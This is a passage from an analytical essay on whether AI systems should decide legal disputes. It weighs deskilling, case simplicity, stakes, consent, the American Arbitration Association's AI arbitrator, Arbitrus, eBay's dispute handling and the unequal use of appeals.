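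A hospital might accept the loss of skill, even if it is real. In a separate randomised trial, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, so patients may still gain overall if the software is nearly always running. The loss is harder to accept for a court that relies on judges to catch the software's mistakes, because they need their own skill to check every draft. Having judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts would also keep some of them in practice.

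### How a court differs from a clinic

Missed errors, misplaced trust and fading skills are problems in both medicine and law. The two professions also differ in five ways that affect how much a machine should be allowed to do.

Doctors often find out later whether they were right. Swedish researchers studying cancer screening could count missed cancers because most eventually caused symptoms or appeared at the next screening. A judge who releases a defendant gets a similar check on the decision, but a judge who sets a rent reduction does not.

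Delay harms a stroke patient directly, because brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment. In most lawsuits, delay does harm through what happens in the meantime, as when witnesses forget what they saw or a debtor runs out of money. A court can reduce some of this harm without deciding faster, for example by ordering a landlord to repair the heating while the case is pending. Someone held on remand is more like the stroke patient, because each day of delay is another day in custody.

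Patients can usually refuse. In Kenya, 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined to join the trial, and they could still see a clinician. The tenant can't decline to be sued, and a court that wrongly orders her to pay can have her wages seized. Several objections to machine judges, including the one about democratic authority, are objections to being forced to obey a machine, so they apply much less to a machine whose advice a patient may ignore.

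There is also normally no loser when a patient gets the right diagnosis. In the rent claim, each euro the tenant saves is a euro the landlord doesn't get, so one of them will look for mistakes in the judgment. Both have a reason to influence whoever decides, whether through a better advocate or a hidden instruction in the file. A radiologist's software rarely encounters anyone who wants it to be wrong. Good results in a hospital therefore don't prove that the same model would remain reliable when two determined opponents try to influence it.

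Finally, unlike doctors, courts owe the public reasons for their decisions. A doctor owes her patient an explanation, but it is confidential and doesn't bind other doctors. Patients also accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, as long as clinical trials show that they work. A court can't offer the losing side that kind of evidence instead of reasons, because most judgments have no outcome to measure.

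Doctors increasingly need to justify how they use AI. In an opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for following or rejecting an AI's recommendation other than that the AI made it. Wisconsin's highest court asked much the same of judges who use COMPAS.

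### Stopping life support

Some medical decisions look much more like judgments. Suppose a man of 74 has been unconscious on a ventilator for three weeks after a stroke. Software trained on earlier patients estimates a 15 percent chance that he will live at home again, probably without being able to speak. Even if that forecast is more accurate than any doctor's, it doesn't settle whether to continue treatment. Some people would accept months of intensive care for such a chance and others would refuse, so the decision depends on which he would choose.

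A patient's daughter remembers him saying that he would never want to live like that. His son, who was also there, thinks their father was talking about a neighbour with dementia. The doctors have to do much of what the judge does in the rent claim. They have to listen to two honest people who remember a conversation differently, ask about things neither has mentioned, and explain their conclusion to the one who disagrees. In England and Wales, the law requires them to act in the patient's best interests, which includes considering his past wishes and values. They can normally stop treatment without going to court if the family agrees, but otherwise a judge may have to decide.

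If the doctors switch off the ventilator and he dies, nobody will learn whether he would have been among the 15 percent. This is the same selective labels problem that arises in bail decisions, and it can also distort the software's forecast. Some earlier patients died because their doctors had given up on them, so the forecast may reflect their doctors' pessimism as well as the facts about strokes.

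Speed matters much less here than it did on the day of the stroke. Another week on the ventilator may show whether he is improving, and it gives his children time to talk. But it may also prolong his suffering.

Software might be better than a patient's family at guessing what he would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, found that relatives correctly predicted patients' treatment choices about 68 percent of the time. A model given his age, his religion and what similar people had chosen might do better. If all that matters is doing what he would have chosen, the family should give a more accurate prediction a lot of weight. If the people who knew him also owe him an effort to understand what he meant, accuracy isn't enough. This is the same disagreement as in the case of Colin, the convicted burglar.

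But while he was well, he could have written down which treatments he would refuse, or told his children to follow the software's prediction if they ever disagreed. The tenant can't choose on her own to have a machine decide, because the landlord must also accept the result.

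## Which decisions could be handed over: simplicity, stakes and consent

Official policy in England and Wales lets machines help judges but not decide cases. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance that senior judges updated in October 2025, applies to judges, their clerks and their assistants. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, stresses in UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) that judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. HMCTS (2026), which runs the courts, promises that AI will not replace judicial decisions, and is exploring its use for transcripts, summaries, searches and anonymisation. A newer statement by the judiciary, from October 2026, seems to keep to this policy. Legal Cheek reported it under the headline "Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)".

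People who want to hand only some decisions to AI usually choose them by how simple the case is, how much is at stake, or whether the parties consent. Janes (2026) reported in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, saw "definitely scope" for AI to decide traffic and parking disputes.

### A parking ticket outside a hospital

Suppose a camera records a car standing for eleven minutes in a no-stopping zone, and the council fines the driver 60 euros. Software could compare the photograph with the rule and confirm the fine in a second. The driver then writes that her son was struggling to breathe and that the nearest available parking space was 400 metres from the hospital. Somebody must then decide whether to believe her, whether this was an emergency, and whether she needed all eleven minutes.

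Nothing in the photograph showed that this ticket would be difficult. Raisul Islam Sourav, a doctoral researcher at the University of Galway, cites this kind of problem in arguing against machine decisions even in minor cases. In an article for The Conversation, also published by Stuff as *Why AI shouldn't decide simple court cases* (2026), he points out that calling a case simple is itself a human decision. A dispute over benefits can look straightforward on paper but matter a great deal to the person who needs the money. He adds that AI can't recognise suffering or remorse as a human can, and that courts have to hear people as well as reach results.

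Someone has to separate the tickets software could handle from those that need a judge, but courts sort cases all the time, and they could leave this sorting largely to the driver. Estonia's payment-order procedure already works that way, since any objection takes the claim off the fast track. Software could confirm the tickets that nobody contests, and those where a record can settle the only dispute, such as whether the driver had paid.

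This solution has a weakness, because the driver might not object. If she assumes the rule has no exceptions, she will pay the 60 euros and never mention her son. A form with the question "Why did you stop there?" would prompt more drivers to explain their circumstances than one with the question "Do you dispute the offence?", and an LLM could ask further questions. But then software would do part of the sorting, and it will make mistakes. Suppose 300 of 10,000 drivers have a good excuse, and the software sends 80 percent of them to a human, along with 5 percent of the rest. The human reviews 725 cases instead of 10,000, but misses 60 drivers with a good excuse.

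In a November 2024 speech quoted by Sourav, Vos suggested different candidates, namely "broadly mechanical decisions" such as the amount of a pension or benefit, or of damages for an injury. Robodebt's calculation of what people on benefits owed also looked mechanical, but it failed for students who had worked for half the year. Damages have a similar problem. If a 19-year-old music student loses a finger, a program can quickly work out her lost earnings, but somebody must first decide whether she would have become a concert pianist or a piano teacher.

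A case that is simple in one respect can therefore be hard in another. What the parties still dispute is a better guide to a case's difficulty than the type of case, which predicts it poorly. If the landlord and tenant in our rent claim agreed on everything except the interest, software could safely calculate it. Courts are not always this cautious. According to Sourav, Taiwan has piloted software that drafts entire rulings in drunk-driving cases, including the verdict, for a judge to approve.

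### The 240 euros that decide a tenancy

Vos argued in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026), a speech at the Old Bailey in February, that most people would be happy with rougher justice for a dispute over £50 than for one over millions. That is surely true when only the £50 is at stake.

A claim for a small sum may still have high stakes. Suppose the law lets a landlord end a lease once the tenant owes two months' rent, which in our case is 1,600 euros. If the judge takes 40 percent off the rent because the flat was cold, the tenant owes 1,440 euros and keeps her home. If the judge takes off 30 percent, she owes 240 euros more, or 1,680 euros, and can lose it. A court that gave every claim under 2,500 euros to software would treat this one as a minor debt, and the tenant could lose her home if the software always took off 30 percent.

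Courts could choose which decisions to automate based on their consequences instead of the sum in dispute. A bus driver fined 80 euros for speeding might lose her licence and then her job. The court won't learn this from the file, but it can ask everyone whether the decision could lead to them losing a home, a job or the right to stay in the country. Some people will exaggerate to get a human judge. That would lead to some unnecessary hearings, which is a less serious mistake than unknowingly letting an automated system decide an eviction.

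Stakes are also hard to use as a dividing line because high stakes can be a reason both for and against automating a decision. In Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, argues for cheap, fast decisions because one dispute can bankrupt a small business and most small businesses can't afford a lawyer. But if a $20,000 dispute can ruin a builder, the case is hardly low-stakes, since either a wrong decision or a two-year wait for the right one could bankrupt him.

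The parties' stakes in a case also don't measure its importance to everyone else. Donoghue v Stevenson, which changed the law of negligence, began with a bottle of ginger beer. A court that handed small claims over to software would have to rely on the software, or on an appeal, to identify a claim that might change the law.

### Agreeing to a machine

Vos relies mainly on consent. In his Sydney lecture of August 2026, shortly before his retirement, he predicted that machines will decide some cases in some places, whatever lawyers think. He expects people to trust such decisions once machines have proved at least as reliable as judges. He thinks many would then rather have an answer in minutes, at little or no cost, than wait months or years for a human decision. This may start with questions that are largely arithmetical, he thinks, such as injury damages or the value of shares in a shareholder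 dispute.

He sees no reason in principle to stop "competent commercial parties" from agreeing to a machine's decision. Courts may not impose one on people who haven't agreed, and consent must be free and fully informed. In his view, the right to a human decision in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases is so deeply rooted in the constitution that only legislation could change it. He also objects on practical grounds, because most countries have neither built nor tested the dedicated models this would require. Even so, he thinks people will probably come to accept machine decisions in small disputes "on economic grounds", at least at first instance, before any appeal.

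Those economic grounds make it harder to tell whether consent is free. Suppose a court offers the tenant a machine's decision tomorrow at no charge, or a judge's in two years for a fee of 200 euros. Arguably, this offer only helps her, because she can still wait for the judge as before and now has another option. Forbidding the machine's decision would deny her a choice she may sensibly want to make.

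However, the state offering her the quick decision is also responsible for the long wait. It owes her a hearing within a reasonable time. If she chooses the machine only because the state has broken that obligation, her choice doesn't release the state from it. The machine's decision might still be good, and she might be glad to have it. But ministers couldn't cite her choice as proof that the public prefers machines, or that the courts need fewer judges.

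A court could test how many litigants consent to a machine's decision only to avoid the wait for a judge. It could offer a random group of litigants the same choice between machine and judge, at the same price, but with a judge available in six weeks. If 70 percent choose the machine when the wait is two years, but only 20 percent do when it is six weeks, then most of those who chose it under the longer wait did so to avoid the delay.

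In his February speech, Vos also asked whether people should be able to agree to a machine's decision in criminal cases. An innocent woman on remand, with a trial date eleven months away, would have a strong reason to accept a machine's verdict tomorrow, even if she thought the machine less accurate than a jury. Her agreement would mostly show that she wanted to get out of prison. People who plead guilty for that reason also consent in a sense, but few would recommend copying that arrangement.

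In civil cases, both sides must also agree to an automated decision, and once a dispute has begun, delay usually suits one of them. A debtor who would rather pay in two years than next week will insist on a human judge, however good the machine is. This suggests that schemes based on real consent will get few cases, and the best-known one had a slow start.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

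Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award, as binding. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch of a system that uses OpenAI's models to draft awards. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The system takes only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. At first it took only construction disputes, but the association now also accepts other commercial disputes.

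The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its descriptions of the system set out these steps:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and any arbitration the contract requires goes ahead in the ordinary way.
2. Each side in turn submits its arguments and evidence, with ten business days for each submission.
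3. The AI summarises the claims, the evidence and the law. The parties correct the summaries and comment on them.
4. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list. The arbitrator edits its account of the key issues, then comments on its analysis of each one.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite it, and then signs it.

On paper, this is a machine-assisted decision. The association insists that only the human decides, although under its rules the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". How much the human contributes will depend on the arbitrator. The parties see the summaries, but according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. A builder who loses therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed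 it with little review. The association told Feiner that arbitrators disagree with the AI about as often as they would with one another. It would be more useful to know who is right when they disagree.

Step 3 has an advantage over many human procedures because the parties can check whether the decision-maker has understood them before it decides. McCormack says they like this more than she had expected. A summary that left out the tenant's thermometer photograph would be much less dangerous if the tenant could read it and object before the decision.

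Vos could not establish whether the value limit was $25,000 or $50,000, and the February 2026 rules contain no limit.

The savings are no clearer. The association claims on its page that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost 35 to 45 percent less. But it also says, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that the time falls from 60 to 75 days down to 30 to 45, which would be a saving of 40 to 50 percent. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the main deadlines add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the stage for comments on the summaries. Most of that is time for people to collect and answer evidence, which a faster model can't shorten.

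The first savings figures did not come from real cases either. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* claimed them in October 2025, three weeks before the launch, on the basis of "early testing". By March 2026, the system had not issued any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributes this partly to the need for both sides to agree. The association has since introduced a simulator that predicts a result from one party's documents, which it hopes will make people less wary.

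### Consent in the small print

A company that wants more machine decisions could overcome the other side's reluctance by getting its agreement in a contract clause, before there is a dispute. Quinn Emanuel confirms that parties can agree to the AI arbitrator in advance. Two building firms with lawyers may well read such a clause, but hardly anyone reads one in a phone contract.

Mayer Brown reports that an official of the association said of the AI arbitrator, "no one can force you to do it". But the association also expects to extend the system to consumer and employment disputes, where the weaker side seldom negotiates the contract. Its new rules for consumer cases already do much to prepare for this, because the AI arbitrator can take cases decided on documents alone. According to Class Defense Blog's *American Arbitration Association announces new consumer and employment arbitration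 rules* (2025), the association now decides consumer disputes of $25,000 or less that way unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary. Previously, either side could insist on a hearing.

If the tenant had signed a lease with such a clause three years before the heating failed, she would have consented in law. But she could hardly have been "fully informed", as Vos requires, because nobody could have told her then which model would decide her case or how often it made mistakes. A legislature could deal with this by recognising only consent given after the dispute has begun. That would protect tenants, but the AI arbitrator's caseload would be small, as it was in its first months.

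### Arbitrus and the Arbitration State

In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe Arbitrus, a product meant to automate arbitration from beginning to end. They claim that it already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are open about their commercial interest. Kimo Gandall is the chief executive of the company that sells Arbitrus, and Kenny McLaren is its chief technology officer.

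The saving looks smaller in their own footnotes, where they imagine an efficient human arbitrator spending 21 hours, at $500 an hour, on a dispute worth up to $75,000. That comes to $10,500, or about the machine's flat price, although they say such a low bill is unusual and that Arbitrus would charge half as much. To test quality, they had the system decide 100 hypothetical cases. They found no hallucinations, no incomplete answers and only two sources that didn't support what the system had cited them for. These results are some evidence that its opinions were complete and well sourced, but such opinions can still favour the wrong side.

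Gandall and colleagues also make a political argument. They treat a contract as a constitution for "a very small country" and see ambiguity as the contract's main defect. They argue that a machine could remove the ambiguity by interpreting every contract predictably. People would choose their own rules and their own automated judge, and courts would have to enforce the results under US arbitration law. As more of life moves onto private platforms, this "Arbitration State" would gradually take over most of the work of public courts. They think formalists should welcome it.

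The argument starts from consent, but if most contract disputes moved to private arbitration, people who never consented would also be affected. Courts would publish fewer judgments, leaving other tenants and landlords with less guidance. The Arbitration State would also need the public courts, at least to seize the assets of people who ignore an award.

Whether those courts would help is uncertain. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government she doubts that US arbitration law covers an award that no human has signed. In January 2026, California's senate approved a bill that would stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, though federal law might override a complete ban.

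### What eBay's customers agree to

Vos's favourite example of machine decisions that people already accept is eBay, which settles most of its disputes without human staff. In February he said the company promises an answer within 48 hours, and by August the figure was 24. These are the company's claims, and a machine may not have decided every dispute that ended without staff. Presumably many end because the seller sends a refund or the parcel turns up.

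Vos concludes that if millions of people are content with this, the formal justice system should pay attention. It should, but eBay's position is very different from a court's. Its users chose the platform and can shop elsewhere if they dislike how it treats them. Most of the disputes probably concern cheap items. eBay's own records often contain the relevant facts, such as when the buyer paid and how the seller described the item. Unlike a court, which has to take the money from somebody, a platform can refund the buyer from its own funds and let the seller keep the payment, because two satisfied customers may be worth more to it than 20 euros.

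The system is therefore good evidence that people will accept quick automated answers about parcels. The closest court cases might be an undisputed invoice or a ticket sent to someone who had sold the car the week before. The tenant's dispute over a phone call has little in common with either.

### Who appeals?

Many people who would let machines decide small cases rely on a right to appeal to a human judge. Vos mentioned this arrangement in February and asked in August whether every case should keep a final human appeal. The arrangement seems a good compromise because the machine handles most cases and a person corrects its mistakes.

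Sourav argues that if people don't trust automated decisions, more of them will appeal, which would add to the backlog and could use up the time saved by automation. Suppose a machine decides 100,000 cases a year. At three hours per case and 1,200 hours per judge, the same work would take 250 judges. If a fifth of the cases go to a human appeal that also takes three hours, the court needs 50 judges. The saving would disappear only if nearly every case were appealed. In the master's thesis *Civil justice in the age of AI*, Deputat looks for ways to stop people from abusing a right to challenge such decisions, but too few appeals may be a bigger problem than too many.

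A right to appeal protects only the people who use it. When Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70 percent of them. The people accused had that right, but many may not have known about the accusation.

Unequal use of appeals can bias a system's outcomes even when its software errs equally against both sides. Suppose the software wrongly decides 500 cases against landlords and 500 against tenants. Landlords often have lawyers, so 300 of them appeal and win, compared with only 50 tenants.

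| | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against landlords | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| Against tenants | 500 | 50 | 450 |

After the appeals, more than twice as many tenants as landlords are left with a wrong decision, although the software treated both sides alike. The gap may widen if the court uses successful appeals to improve the model, because six out of seven of the mistakes it learns from will be mistakes against landlords, and the next version will avoid those first. Human courts have the same weakness, since rich litigants appeal more often there too. But who appeals matters more when a machine decides the cases, because the court then relies on appeals for nearly all its human judgement.

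A court could reduce the gap by letting people appeal for free with a single click, and by automatically sending a case to a judge if someone could lose their home. Random checks, like those described for finding uniform errors, would also catch mistakes that nobody complained about.

Arbitration offers much less protection than this. The AI arbitrator's rules give the parties ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typing or calculation errors. American courts can overturn an award if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, misbehaved or was biased, but they generally can't examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that a hallucinated citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award. Canadian law may be stricter. In April 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*, a Quebec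 court annulled an award that relied on nonexistent judgments and held that an arbitrator can't delegate his decision to an LLM. Someone who agrees to AI-led arbitration in the United States is usually also giving up a proper appeal before having seen the draft.

### One court for the poor and another for the rich

Sourav's most serious objection is that machine decisions would create two tiers of justice. Some people would put their case to a human judge and others to software, and in his view only the first group would get a fair trial.

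The usual reply is that there are already two tiers, and that the lower one offers nothing. It includes McCormack's small businesses and the people Briggs found shut out of the civil courts. For them, a machine that is right nine times out of ten may be a large improvement. Refusing a builder a machine's decision because he deserves a judge does him no good if he can't afford to go to court.

This reply works only as long as the machine replaces nothing. Once the builder can get a cheap decision from a machine, the government has less reason to fund judges. Ten years later, the wait for a judge may have grown from two years to five, and the machine will still compare well with the alternative. As with speed, the machine should therefore be compared with what the state could reasonably provide, rather than with courts that the state has allowed to deteriorate.

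Machines would not necessarily be the lower tier. At present, businesses are the customers for AI-led arbitration. Filing a claim costs $2,500, roughly what our landlord is suing for, so he and the tenant have to wait for the public court's human judge. If machines become more accurate than judges as well as faster, the people left with a human judge may be the ones who complain. McCormack would still keep criminal cases and those that citizens bring against the government "in courthouses and in public". The state is a party to both kinds of case, so the public has an interest in watching them.

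A state can avoid sorting people by wealth if it uses software for the first decision in every case of a given type. The Porsche owner and the bus driver would then both start with the software when they contest a speeding fine. They would still be unequal on appeal, because he would pay a lawyer to write his and she would have only an evening to write hers. The court could spend some of the money the software saves on helping her with the appeal.
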